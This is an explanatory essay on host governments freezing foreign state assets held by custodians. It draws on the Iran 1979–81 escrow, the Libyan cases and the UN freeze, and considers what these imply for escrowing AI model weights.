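# Host governments freezing foreign state assets held by custodians, and what this means for escrow of AI model weights

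## How a state's money is held abroad, and what a freeze does

States keep much of their foreign money in other countries, with institutions that have to obey the host government's law. That government can order an institution to stop serving the foreign state, as happened to Iran in 1979, Afghanistan in 2021 and Russia in 2022. A country that relies on a foreign AI model could face the same problem. It might want a third party to keep a copy of the model, but the third party would also have a government to obey.

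A custodian is an institution that holds assets for a depositor, such as a state or central bank, and moves them only on authorised instructions. The host government is the government of the country where the custodian is located or incorporated, and whose law therefore binds the custodian.

### Why central banks keep reserves abroad

Central banks hold reserves as a kind of insurance. If investors suddenly pull their money out of a country, or the price of its main export collapses, the central bank sells dollars or euros to the banks and firms that need them. *Gold in Central Bank Reserves* (Mak and Vaccaro-Grange, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, describes how central banks usually divide their reserves into a liquidity tranche, which they must be able to sell immediately and at little cost, and an investment tranche, where they can accept more risk for a better return.

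Central banks keep most of their foreign assets in other countries because those assets cannot be brought home. A dollar balance is a claim on a bank and exists only on that bank's books. Nearly all government bonds are now entries in an electronic register rather than paper certificates. Gold is the big exception, because a central bank can lock it in its own vault. Mak and Vaccaro-Grange count possible protection against sanctions among gold's attractions, but they advise keeping it out of the liquidity tranche. Its price swings, and its market is much smaller than the market for US Treasury securities. About $134 billion of gold changes hands in London on an average day, against more than $1 trillion of Treasuries. So a state that wants reserves it can use in a crisis has to leave most of them where another government can freeze them.

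Host countries have their own reasons for accepting foreign states' money. On 3 May 1917 the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed to open accounts on each other's books (Potter 2018, *The Federal Reserve and central bank cooperation over the past 100 years*). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) runs these accounts for the whole Federal Reserve. Its *Providing Banking Services to Central Banks and Relevance to Monetary Policy Implementation* (2015) still lists reciprocity among the reasons for the service, along with support for the currency's role as a reserve asset. Reciprocity has weakened since 1917, however. The United States keeps its own foreign currency reserves in euros and yen, so most of the states that bank in New York hold nothing comparable that they could freeze in return.

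### Deposits, securities and the chain of custodians

The ECB describes foreign currency reserves as consisting of securities and deposits, and the New York Fed offers an account for each. A deposit account holds dollars that the New York Fed owes the foreign central bank, while a custody account records securities or gold that the central bank owns. According to the New York Fed's fact sheet *Central Bank International Account Services*, more than 200 account holders have over 550 accounts. An older Gulf Times report said the accounts held $3.3 trillion, about half of the world's official dollar reserves. It also said that American officials could learn about money moving in and out of the accounts, although the New York Fed had advertised the service as confidential.

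The New York Fed estimated in 2015 that central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks in Basel, held about half of the reserves kept as deposits, and that central banks had custody of about 60 per cent of those kept as government securities. Most of the rest was with commercial institutions, where the chain of custody can be longer. For example, a central bank in Asia might hold a European government bond through an account at a large custodian bank in London, which might in turn hold it through an account at a central securities depository such as Euroclear in Brussels. A depository records who holds securities and settles trades in them, but its books may show the London bank's name and not the central bank's. Each institution keeps its own ledger, and a sale has to pass through all of them. A government with power over any one of these institutions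 can therefore block the bond's transfer, even if the central bank has never dealt with that institution directly.

When a bond matures, the borrower's repayment passes down the same chain, but if the depositor's account is frozen, the cash stops there. Setser's *How to Use Russia's Frozen Assets* describes this at Euroclear, where almost all of Russia's frozen bonds have now turned into cash.

### Where a freeze stops a payment

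Suppose a central bank wants to pay a grain supplier $10 million from its account at the New York Fed. When it opened the account, it signed an account agreement and supplied a list of the people who may give instructions, according to the New York Fed's internal compliance manual.

One of those people now sends an instruction over SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages. SWIFT carries the message but no money, and its authentication protocols are meant to establish that the message comes from the account holder. *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, quotes at length a 2016 letter in which the New York Fed describes what happens next. Software screens the instruction for sanctions and for formatting faults, and an employee reviews the small minority of messages that it flags. If nothing is wrong, the New York Fed takes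 $10 million off the central bank's balance, and the supplier's bank receives the same amount. The New York Fed then notifies the central bank that it has made the payment.

A freeze takes effect when the New York Fed screens a payment message. Even if the message is authentic, correctly formatted and sent by the rightful owner, the New York Fed makes no entry, so the balance stays the same and the account stays in the owner's name. The New York Fed then has ten business days to report the blocked payment to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the sanctions office of the US Treasury. It must also report once a year on everything it still holds blocked.

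These checks do little to protect the depositor. In February 2016 criminals sent 35 forged orders over SWIFT to move about $951 million out of Bangladesh's account. The New York Fed executed five of them, worth $101 million. It held back the other 30 because the sanctions screen happened to flag several, and the employee who reviewed those found the whole batch suspicious. According to the letter in The Daily Star, the screening is "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer" but to keep the New York Fed from sending dollars to a sanctioned person or place. Fortune (2016) likewise reported that the reviews looked mainly for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

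### Freeze, attachment and confiscation

A freeze is an order that forbids moving or using an asset but doesn't change who owns it. The American legal term is blocking. OFAC explains that the property is "not seized" and that the owner keeps title but needs permission to exercise the usual rights of ownership.

Suppose a state has $100 million with a custodian abroad. If the host government freezes the account, the state still owns the full $100 million but cannot spend any of it. Now suppose there is no freeze, but a construction company claims that the state owes it $30 million for a harbour. The company can ask a court for an attachment, an order that secures or takes an asset to satisfy a private claim. If the court grants it, $30 million must stay in the account during the case and goes to the company if it wins. The state can still use the other $70 million. If the host government instead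 confiscates the account, it permanently takes ownership of the money without the state's consent. The account falls to zero, and the state has at best a claim for compensation.

In practice, these distinctions are less clear. A creditor may try to attach money that a government has already frozen, and the depositor then has to overcome both the freeze and the creditor's claim. A freeze can also last so long that ownership is worth very little. The United States has kept Cuban property frozen since 1963. The legal difference still matters to the custodian, because it owes the depositor the full $100 million throughout a freeze and must pay it when the freeze ends.

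Central bank immunity protects a foreign central bank's property from court proceedings and attachment, so the construction company normally could not collect from the reserves. Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity also restrains a government that freezes reserves by executive order, with no court involved.

### Penalties and licences

A custodian that ignored a freeze would face heavy penalties. Most American freezes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Its regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, set the maximum civil penalty at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum has been $377,700 since January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation*, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the 2025 levels carry over into 2026. Transfers of reserves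 are so large that the second measure would apply, so a custodian that released $100 million could owe $200 million. Wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, which gives the employees who handle transfers a personal reason to obey a freeze even if their institution objects to it.

The statute also protects a custodian that complies in good faith from being held liable by the depositor in an American court. Foreign courts need not respect that kind of protection. Russia's central bank is suing Euroclear for the return of its reserves, the trade publication PostTrade 360 reports.

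The lawful way to use frozen assets is under a licence. OFAC issues general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions may use, and specific licences, which it grants to applicants case by case. The New York Fed's manual describes three possibilities for a frozen account there. OFAC may allow normal service to resume in full, or it may allow only a single transfer out, on the depositor's instructions. It may also direct the New York Fed to pay the money to a particular beneficiary, in which case the host government chooses the recipient.

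### What a custodian can do to resist

A freeze is unusually hard to defy because it requires only inaction. A custodian can defy an order to hand something over by doing nothing, but to defy a freeze it has to enter the forbidden transfer in its books and then get the next bank in the chain to accept the money. That bank is often subject to the same host government.

Some custodians are also unlikely to try. The aims listed in the New York Fed's manual include protecting customers against improper transfers, but also protecting the US government's interests in its relations with other countries. A private custodian has more of a commercial motive to try, because its business depends largely on depositors regarding it as neutral. Karel Lannoo, who heads the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told PostTrade 360 that a claim on the assets inside Europe's custody system would endanger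 Euroclear and the financial system around it.

It can go to court, but American judges give the executive wide latitude in foreign affairs, and the freeze normally stays in force while they decide. Lobbying has worked better, at least against measures that go further than a freeze. In December 2025 EU leaders dropped a plan to lend Russia's frozen balances to Ukraine, though they kept the balances frozen. Member states had objected to the plan's legal and financial risks, which Belgium, where Euroclear is based, had stressed most.

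A block takes effect immediately, and the custodian then has ten business days to report it. The custodian has more discretion over paying money out. Even after OFAC has granted a licence, the New York Fed may ask a court to settle a dispute over who owns the property. This protects the true owner from a wrong payment, but it also means that the custodian's discretion tends to keep the money where it is.

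Moving assets to another country mostly helps depositors, and only if they do it before a freeze. Once a freeze is in place, moving the asset abroad is itself prohibited. An American custodian cannot avoid the freeze by keeping the asset at a foreign branch, because OFAC's rules cover US companies' foreign branches and anything in a US person's possession or control. Russia moved almost all its dollars out of American custodians in the summer of 2019, but Setser points out that this did not protect most of its reserves, because European governments joined the freeze in 2022.

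### The idea of weight escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something and must hand it over when an agreed event, the release trigger, occurs. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, with suitable software and chips, are enough to run an AI model. In weight escrow, a developer deposits its weights with a third party, for release to named states or firms if those recipients lose their normal access. Papers on AI agreements discuss related ideas. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers having the United States place money or even computing resources in escrow to make a promise of restraint believable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) looks at chips that would not run a new model until its owner had shared it with other states, and concludes that such a rule would be hard to enforce without a third party acting as an escrow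 provider.

States might want such a deposit because access to the most capable closed models resembles a bank balance, in that the developer can stop answering the customer's requests. In June 2026 Anthropic gave European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model Claude Mythos 5. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut them off (Andersson Lipcsey 2026). The government lifted the controls within weeks, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department kept the power to withdraw access again. According to Lawfare, the White House science office has not guaranteed partner countries uninterrupted access.

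Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, advise states in this position to store weights locally as a fallback. That is possible with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model has a strong reason to refuse, because whoever holds the weights may be able to use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains. Escrow is an attempt at a compromise in which the foreign state receives the weights only if it loses access. The state would still need the machines to run them. The developer of Kimi K3, a large open model, recommends installations of 64 or more specialised chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The escrow holder would also be subject to a host government, which could forbid the release just as it could forbid a payment.

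## Iran, 1979 to 1981: a freeze ended through escrow accounts

On 4 November 1979, demonstrators overran the US embassy in Tehran and took the Americans inside hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's state assets. Iran released the last 52 hostages on 20 January 1981, after $7.955 billion of its frozen assets had reached escrow accounts in London.

### The order of 14 November 1979

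According to a 1984 US Department of Justice history of the crisis, a Treasury watch officer read a French news agency report at 4.45 a.m. on 14 November 1979 saying that Iran was about to withdraw its money from American banks. The Treasury Secretary, William Miller, woke President Carter an hour later. At eight Carter signed the freeze order, which officials had been drafting for several days.

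*Executive Order 12170* (Carter, 1979) blocked all property of the Iranian state and its central bank, Bank Markazi, within US jurisdiction. It also blocked any of their property that "persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" held or controlled, so the freeze extended to the foreign branches of American banks.

In *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), an ADST oral history, Mark Feldman, then a State Department lawyer, recalls that Miller at first gave only financial reasons for the freeze. Miller apparently feared that a politically motivated freeze would alarm Saudi Arabia and other depositors. This fear changed the wording of the announcement but did not stop the freeze. Feldman thought nobody would believe the financial pretext, and the government soon dropped it.

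Carter could not yet give the amounts when he announced the order in *Blocking Iranian Government Property*. The New York Fed held about $2.5 billion, including 1.6 million ounces of gold. Foreign branches of American banks held about $5.5 billion, counting interest. Deposits at banks inside the United States must have come to roughly $2 billion, because half of them was enough to fill a $1 billion account under the later settlement. Feldman remembers a final total of around $9 billion, slightly less than the sum of these figures.

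### Dollar deposits in London

Deposits at American banks' foreign branches caused the most legal trouble. Suppose Bank Markazi had $100 million at an American bank's London branch. The bank owed that money in London, and Britain had not forbidden it to pay. But the branch was part of an American company, which faced penalties at home if it paid.

The United States argued that the International Monetary Fund's rules on exchange controls allowed the order to apply abroad. Bank Markazi sued in London and Paris. In December 1979 an American delegation that included Feldman asked the British government to urge the High Court to apply the act of state doctrine, under which courts decline to judge the official acts of a foreign government. The British replied that English law had no such doctrine and that ministers should not intervene with judges.

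The deposits stayed frozen anyway. Feldman recalls no proceedings in the London case, whereas the US Department of Justice describes major litigation in English, French and German courts. Either way, the settlement of January 1981 ended the dispute before any court had resolved it. An English judge ruled on the question only in 1987, in a case about Libyan deposits, and the delay suited the US government.

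### The banks as creditors

The American banks that held Iran's deposits had also lent it about $4 billion, so they were not neutral custodians. The freeze prevented Iran from paying interest on some of the loans. When the banks declared those loans in default, Iran was also in default under the terms of other loans. The Treasury allowed the banks' foreign branches to deduct what Iran owed them from the Iranian deposits they held.

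In the United States, the Treasury began licensing attachments of the frozen assets on 23 November 1979, but claimants still could not get a final judgment, and the Treasury could revoke the licences at any time. Banks, contractors and investors eventually filed about 400 suits. ADST quotes Feldman calling the attachments "a two-edged sword". They put pressure on Iran, which was bound to demand an end to the lawsuits before it released any hostages. In the summer of 1980 the government asked the courts to suspend the cases, and a significant number of judges refused.

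Officials also considered confiscating the assets. Carter's emergency powers allowed him to freeze them indefinitely, but in March 1980 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that he could not take ownership of them without a declaration of war or a new statute. The lawyers later warned that foreign courts might refuse to recognise the seizure of deposits abroad.

### How the escrow worked

In September 1980 Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, set four conditions for releasing the hostages: the return of the former Shah's wealth, the cancellation of American claims, the release of the frozen assets and a promise that the United States would not interfere in Iran. Iraq went to war with Iran later that month, which seems to have made Iran's government more eager to settle. From November Algeria carried proposals between the American and Iranian governments, whose negotiators never met.

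In December Iran demanded $24 billion, but by early January it was asking for the immediate return of $9.5 billion in frozen assets. The American negotiators replied that they could not move the deposits at banks inside the United States that quickly, because the holders would go to court first. The New York Fed and the foreign branches could pay at once, and on 15 January the two sides agreed on $7.955 billion from those sources.

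Iran insisted on receiving the money at the same time as it gave up the hostages. Since neither government trusted the other to go second, they needed someone to hold the money in between. They also needed a text that Iran would accept, as it refused to sign a bilateral agreement with the United States. The result was the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main text of the Algiers Accords, to which both governments declared their adherence. The Bank of England would act as custodian, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent, and the exchange would proceed as follows:

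1. The New York Fed sells Iran's US government securities and sends the proceeds to the Bank of England, together with Iran's gold and other assets. The foreign branches of American banks send their Iranian deposits there through the New York Fed.
2. The Bank of England credits everything to accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank and confirms when the total reaches $7.955 billion.
3. Iran lets the 52 hostages leave.
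4. The Algerian government certifies to its central bank that all 52 have safely left Iran. This certificate is the release trigger.
5. Algeria's central bank instructs the Bank of England to pay out the money.

Until Algeria issued the certificate, either the United States or Iran could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice but the hostages left within those three days, Iran would still get the benefit of the money. If they did not, the Bank of England would return everything to the United States. The United States, the New York Fed, Bank Markazi and Algeria's central bank signed the escrow agreement, and none of them could amend or cancel it without the written consent of the other three.

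American courts had attached some of the assets the New York Fed was about to send abroad. A private bank that ignored those attachments would have been in contempt of court. In October 1980 the Justice Department's lawyers had concluded that the New York Fed could move the money on the President's order without asking the courts first, and that judges would be wrong to punish it for doing so. Carter then issued an order that "licensed, authorized, directed, and compelled" the New York Fed to make the transfer. He also cancelled the attachments and told the foreign branches to reverse any deductions they had made.

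### The last night

Warren Christopher, the chief American negotiator, initialled the accords in Algiers at 3 a.m. Washington time on 19 January, a day and a half before Carter left office.

Bank Markazi then rejected a technical annex containing model payment instructions. The parties instead added a sentence to the escrow agreement promising to resolve difficulties in good faith. The US Department of Justice lists the annex as executed, but only by the other three institutions. Telex codes for some of the bank transfers failed during the night, and Carter personally intervened to get billions of dollars moving. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *11th-hour drama*, there were also reports of a missing Iranian signature on the escrow account, which Iran's negotiator denied.

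At 4 a.m. on 20 January the White House announced that the assets had reached Federal Reserve accounts in London and Washington (*Money snarl keeps hostages waiting*, wire report in the Daily Emerald, 1981). They still had to be transferred into escrow. Iran freed the hostages at about 12.30 p.m., half an hour after Ronald Reagan became president. Algeria certified their departure, and its central bank told the Bank of England to pay.

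### Who got the money

Only $2.87 billion of the $7.955 billion, a little over a third, went straight to Iran. Most of the rest was for paying Iran's debts to banks. A separate Security Account, which the parties funded later from deposits inside the United States, covered other American claims.

| Purpose | Amount | Custodian | Who could order payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to Bank Markazi | $2.870 billion | Bank of England, until paid out | Algeria's central bank |
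| Loans from groups of banks that included an American bank | $3.667 billion | New York Fed | New York Fed, for the US Treasury |
| Other loans from American banks, and disputed interest | $1.418 billion | Bank of England | Algeria's central bank, after a settlement or arbitration award |
| Security Account for awards to American claimants | $1 billion | A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank | Algeria's central bank, to pay the Tribunal's awards |

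The loan repayments benefited Iran by reducing what it owed, but it had lost the choice of when to repay and which creditors to pay first. By October 1984, more than half of the 49 American banks with claims on the $1.418 billion had settled, for about $1.4 billion in total.

### Dames & Moore v. Regan

The deposits at banks inside the United States were due to be transferred within six months. Half of each transfer would go to Iran and half to the Security Account, until that account reached $1 billion. Everything after that would go to Iran.

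By then the hostages were free, and the new administration could have backed out. The Justice Department's lawyers advised Reagan that there was a persuasive case for treating the accords as void under international law, because Iran had obtained them by force. They added that he would have to keep or repudiate the whole agreement. After a month's review, he announced on 24 February 1981 that he would honour it.

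The Treasury told the banks that they did not have to hand over the deposits until the courts had definitively upheld its power to order the transfer. The government therefore looked for a claimant who would take the question to the Supreme Court before the 19 July deadline. Two federal appeals courts upheld the President's actions, but a trial judge in New York ruled against them. Dames & Moore, a Californian engineering firm with a claim against Iran, asked the Supreme Court to hear its case before the appeals court ruled, and the justices agreed.

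The US Supreme Court decided *Dames & Moore v. Regan* on 2 July 1981, 17 days before the deadline. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allowed the President to cancel the attachments and order the transfer of the assets. The claimants were not entitled to compensation for losing their attachments, because they had obtained them under revocable Treasury licences. A passage of the opinion reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) describes frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" for the President, which individual claimants should not be able to take from him.

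The Court found no statute that specifically authorised Reagan's order suspending the lawsuits themselves. It upheld the order anyway, because presidents had long settled citizens' claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice. Claimants who thought the suspension had deprived them of property could still seek compensation from the United States in another court.

The judgment helped Iran get its money, but by confirming the power of the government that had frozen it. The President could freeze a foreign state's assets, let Americans attach them and then cancel the attachments once he had made a deal, but the ruling gave that state no right to a deal.

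### The Security Account

The accords moved most of the American claims to a new body in The Hague, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Claimants were giving up their attachments and wanted some assurance that Iran would pay if they won, which the Security Account provided. Iran had to replenish the account whenever its balance fell below $500 million, until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it. Iran would then receive whatever remained.

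This account had to last for years, and the parties took more care over its host government than they had in January. Diplomatic notes in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), set out rules for the account in a separate agreement, so that the account would not have to wait for a full treaty on the Tribunal's status. Algeria also asked the Netherlands to protect the Algerian central bank in its role as escrow agent there.

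By October 1984 the Tribunal had made 111 awards to American claimants, worth about $306 million, and the account still held about $720 million. Iran had challenged several awards in the Dutch courts and then withdrawn the challenges. In September 1984 two Iranian arbitrators assaulted a colleague from a third country, and the Tribunal suspended its proceedings. The account made successful claimants less dependent on Iran's goodwill, although Iran still had to replenish it.

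### Why the parties honoured the escrow

The London escrow had to last only a few hours. Release of the money depended on 52 people leaving Iran, all named on a list that the United States had given to Algeria, so there was little room for dispute about whether the condition had been met. Both sides also had a strong reason to complete the exchange. If Iran had kept the hostages, the money would have gone back to the United States, and if the United States had stopped the transfer, the hostages would have stayed in Tehran.

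The choice of London helped too. Once the assets were at the Bank of England, American courts could no longer easily hold them up, and the British government had no claim on them. According to Time, Iran was likely to trust the Bank of England because the Bank had protested loudly against the freeze.

All these advantages depended on the host government wanting the release. Carter used his emergency powers to compel the New York Fed to pay, to cancel the attachments and to override the banks' deductions. Without those orders, there would have been nothing to put in escrow. The accords provided a safe way to carry out a decision Washington had already made, but they could not have forced Washington to make it.

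The transfers from banks inside the United States are a harder test, because they took months and the hostages were already home. Reagan honoured them too, even though his lawyers had given him grounds to refuse. But doing so still served American interests. The transfers would fund the Security Account, and repudiating the accords would have left American claimants without the Tribunal and put the United States in a dispute over money that had already left the country. The episode is therefore little evidence of how an escrow would fare if the host government wanted to prevent the release.

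### What stayed in dispute

Iran never got the Shah's wealth through the accords. The United States promised to freeze the family's American property and to tell the courts that sovereign immunity did not bar Iran's claims. Iran had sued the Shah and his wife in New York for $56 billion. New York's highest court dismissed the suit in 1984 because it had too little connection with the state, and held that the accords did not guarantee Iran a hearing.

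The $3.667 billion at the New York Fed also led to a dispute, because it was more than the loans required. Iran had already paid some of the foreign lenders directly, so the banks sent those lenders' shares back. The annex that Bank Markazi rejected on the last night would have moved any surplus to the account for other bank debts, then sent the remainder to Iran. Without the annex, no clause covered the surplus. The United States accepted that Iran had an interest in the money, but argued that only a new agreement could release it.

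With interest, the account had grown to $485 million by March 1986. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, in *A15 doc 802-T-Award (20 August 1986)* (1986), found that the United States could not keep the surplus indefinitely, because it had promised to restore Iran's financial position as far as possible. The Tribunal ordered the two governments to agree on how much the remaining claims required and to transfer the rest to Iran at once. The surplus was held up in the only account that the host government's own central bank controlled, while the accounts under Algeria's control had clear rules for any money left over.

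Iran had also paid about $400 million into an American fund for weapons it never received. It claimed the money back before the Tribunal, and the United States returned it in January 2016 with $1.3 billion in interest.

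## Libya and Iraq: spreading assets across several countries

The Algiers Accords ended the dispute over Iran's London deposits before any English judge ruled on it. Five years later the United States froze Libya's assets in the same way, and a Libyan bank sued in London and won. Its victory is the best evidence that spreading assets across several countries makes a state safer. But in 2011 the UN Security Council ordered every member state to freeze Libyan state assets, and about $33 billion was still frozen in 2025.

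### The deposit at Bankers Trust

*Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, an article in a British law journal, describes how the Libyan Arab Foreign Bank, which was tied to the Libyan government, kept dollars in two accounts with Bankers Trust, a New York bank. The Libyan bank made its everyday payments from a New York account that earned no interest and kept its spare money in an interest-bearing account at the London branch. At 2 p.m. each day, Bankers Trust was supposed to leave $500,000 in the New York account and transfer the excess to London.

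On 8 January 1986 the London account held $131.5 million, and another $161.4 million was due to arrive from New York, but Bankers Trust never sent it. According to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co*, a case summary for law students, the New York Fed had asked the bank's chairman the day before to report any unusual Libyan transfers. On the 8th the Fed repeatedly urged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary before he released any Libyan money. The chairman was on the phone with the Treasury Secretary when he learned that President Ronald Reagan had frozen Libya's assets, including those at American banks' foreign branches. Reagan had signed the order at about 4.10 p.m., two hours after the transfer was due.

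Bankers Trust's London branch was now subject to different rules from two host governments, because Britain had not frozen any Libyan assets. The Libyan bank demanded its money in April 1986 and sued in London when Bankers Trust refused to pay.

The British government disliked an American order that covered bank branches in London, but it quietly helped the American side. The UK Treasury's *Sanctions Against Libya Following Acts of Terrorism* (1986), a file of confidential papers, records that the Bank of England suggested expert witnesses for Bankers Trust. Officials also drafted a passage for a speech by the Attorney General, promising that Britain would "not object to this particular measure and will not undermine it". The official who sent the draft to the Chancellor added that Britain would much rather the Americans had left the branches out. Britain did not impose a freeze of its own,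 so the judge had no British order to apply.

### Why the court ordered payment

Mr Justice Staughton ruled for the Libyan bank in September 1987, in a judgment that lawyers usually cite from the 1989 law reports. He had to decide which country's law governed the deposits. According to an American case report, *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co* (1988), he concluded that English law probably governed part of the contract and New York law the rest. He accepted that splitting a contract this way was unusual, but courts had sometimes done it before, and for some purposes they treated a bank's branch as separate from its head office. He therefore applied English law to the London account.

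Under English law, a foreign prohibition does not normally excuse a debtor. There is an exception if paying the debt necessarily involves an illegal act in the place where the debtor has to perform it. Bankers Trust argued that any payment would involve an illegal act in the United States. The High Court's *Celestial Judgment* of 2023, in a later dispute about sanctions on Russia, retraces how Staughton tested this claim against each method of payment:

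- An electronic dollar transfer would pass through an American clearing system, so it would be illegal there.
- A clearing system outside the United States would not help, because the banks would ultimately have to settle in the United States.
- A banker's draft probably had the same problem, though Staughton did not need to decide the point.
- Bankers Trust could hand over dollar notes in London without doing anything illegal in New York.
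- It could also pay in sterling.

Bankers Trust had no excuse for not paying, because the Libyan bank was entitled to demand cash or sterling in London. The award included the $161.4 million because Bankers Trust should have sent it to London before the freeze began.

Bankers Trust still did not pay. It was preparing an appeal when the US Treasury licensed it on 9 October 1987 to comply with the judgment, according to MEES's *US Allows Bankers Trust to Repay Libya* (1987). In a report to Congress, the White House (1988) put the sum at about $292 million plus interest and stressed that the licence covered only this lawsuit. The report did not explain the decision, but without a licence the bank would have had to either defy an English court or break American law.

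Libya recovered this money after 21 months but waited far longer for most of what the United States had frozen. President George W. Bush did not lift the restrictions on about $1.3 billion until September 2004, according to MEED's *US lifts trade sanctions* (2004).

Another English judge followed most of Staughton's reasoning in the Libyan bank's similar suit against Manufacturers Hanover Trust. But the argument about cash has limits. In the 2023 case, the London branch of UniCredit, an Italian-owned bank, argued that its contracts required dollar transfers to named accounts, which ruled out banknotes and sterling. It lost, and other banks worried that they might have to pay in cash wherever sanctions blocked a transfer, but the Court of Appeal overturned the decision in 2024 (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Do you take cash?*, 2024). Cash also can't replace the government bonds in which central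 banks hold much of their reserves.

### How a UN freeze binds a custodian

Libya's dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, faced an armed uprising in February 2011. The Security Council imposed an asset freeze in Resolution 1970 on 26 February and extended it to Libya's main financial institutions in Resolution 1973 on 17 March. These included the central bank, the National Oil Corporation and the Libyan Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund that invests oil revenue abroad. Council members feared that Gaddafi would spend the money on repression, according to International Crisis Group's *Frozen Billions* (2025).

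The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures in response to a threat to peace. Such a resolution binds states, not banks, so each state has to pass its own law or regulation that obliges custodians to freeze the assets and penalises them if they disobey. Accordingly, Resolution 2819, which the Council adopted in April 2026, contains decisions and requests addressed to states but merely "encourages" financial institutions to cooperate (reprinted in Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*, 2026).

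Exceptions work the same way. If the wealth fund wants to pay salaries from an account at Euroclear, it has to ask the Belgian government, which notifies the Council's sanctions committee. Belgium can authorise Euroclear to pay only if the committee doesn't object. Euroclear cannot ask the committee for permission itself.

In 1986 the only prohibition on paying a Libyan depositor in London was American, so Staughton could order payment. In 2011 Britain had its own freeze, so a depositor could no longer win by showing that English law governed the account. Moving the claim to Paris or Frankfurt would not have helped either.

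### Where Libya's money was

The wealth fund was worth roughly $56 billion when the war began and says it is now worth about $70 billion. According to its staff, the roughly $33 billion still frozen is abroad and the rest is inside Libya. The fund publishes no breakdown by country. It holds or manages more than $1 billion in Britain. The Libyan Investment Authority's undated notice *Brussels court rules in favor of LIA* puts the fund's assets at Euroclear at $15 billion. If these figures are right, nearly half of the frozen money is with a single depository in Brussels.

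Libya's central bank has also placed between $17 billion and $20 billion of the fund's money in foreign accounts, mainly with European banks. The fund could not tell Crisis Group whether this was part of the $33 billion. UN experts have accused Gaddafi's government of obscuring the ownership structure to launder embezzled money. Fifteen years after the freeze began, Resolution 2819 asks states to support an audit to establish how much of the fund's money is frozen and in which countries.

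Having assets in several countries also raised the question of whose instructions the custodians should follow. After 2014 rival Libyan governments each appointed their own managers, and at one point at least four people claimed to run the fund. In 2020 an English court upheld the internationally recognised government's choice of chairman. Its judgment covered only the assets in Britain, but Libyans applied it to the whole fund.

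### The interest at Euroclear

The host governments all had to apply the same resolutions but interpreted them differently. Belgium treated the freeze as covering the fund's investments but not the interest and dividends on them. Euroclear therefore sent these earnings to accounts in Luxembourg, Bahrain and Britain, as Belgium later acknowledged (Al Arabiya's *Libya admits to receiving interest payment of frozen funds, but questions remain* (2018)).

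The fund said it had received the interest up to October 2017 but did not say who had ultimately benefited. It defended the payments as legal and said the freeze also did not cover interest in Britain, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg, according to Zaptia (2018), in *LIA aware of interest being moved out of Belgium*. But UN experts found that Belgium had violated the sanctions (Libyan Express' *UN report*). Later in 2018, the sanctions committee confirmed in its guidance that the freeze covered interest too.

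It is unclear how much Euroclear paid out. The Libya Observer, citing a Belgian newspaper, put the total at €2.7 billion since 2011, but the other sums in its article are inconsistent with one another.

In October 2017 a Belgian investigating judge seized the fund's assets at Euroclear, which put them under a Belgian restraint as well as the UN freeze. The Brussels Court of Appeal lifted the seizures on 21 January 2025, according to the Libyan Investment Authority's *Lifting Seizures on the LIA's Funds in Brussels* (2025), but the UN freeze stayed in place.

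That freeze has also protected Libya from the governments hosting its assets. Belgium asked the UN for permission to release some of the fund's money to pay debts that other Libyan entities allegedly owed. The UN refused, according to *LIA welcomes UN rejection of Belgium's demand* (Zaptia, 2021). If Belgium had frozen the assets on its own, it could have licensed the payment without asking anyone.

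### Getting out of the freeze

In December 2011, two months after Gaddafi's death, the UN and the United States lifted their sanctions on Libya's central bank so that the money could help rebuild the country (Central Banking's *UN and US lift sanctions on Libyan central bank*). The wealth fund stayed on the list because it had no board and a holdover from the old regime still ran it. Its new chairman then advised the government to finish an audit before asking for relief. By the time the government might have asked, rival factions were fighting in Tripoli and the UN Security Council was unwilling to release the money.

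Crisis Group considers the delay partly lucky, since the Libyan institutions that regained their money have faced corruption allegations. But the freeze was expensive. As bonds matured, the fund accumulated an estimated $20 billion to $33 billion in cash that it could not reinvest and that lost value to inflation. The fund says that Euroclear also charged it $33 million in negative interest between 2017 and 2022, although UN experts noted that the fund had not yet paid. In December 2024, UN experts reported that ten states and 16 financial institutions had repeatedly broken the rules of the freeze, and that some breaches had eroded the assets.

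The experts also recommended letting the fund invest its cash, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that tracks the Council's work. The Council agreed in Resolution 2769 on 16 January 2025, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining. Under the resolution, the fund may put frozen cash into low-risk time deposits at institutions it selects (United Nations, *Security Council Updates Sanctions Regime on Libya, Extends Mandate until May 2026*, 2025) and into fixed-income instruments (Zawya, *Libya's wealth fund says Belgian court lifts Euroclear asset seizures*). The investments and the income from them stay frozen. The fund had also asked to trade shares, but the Council did not allow it.

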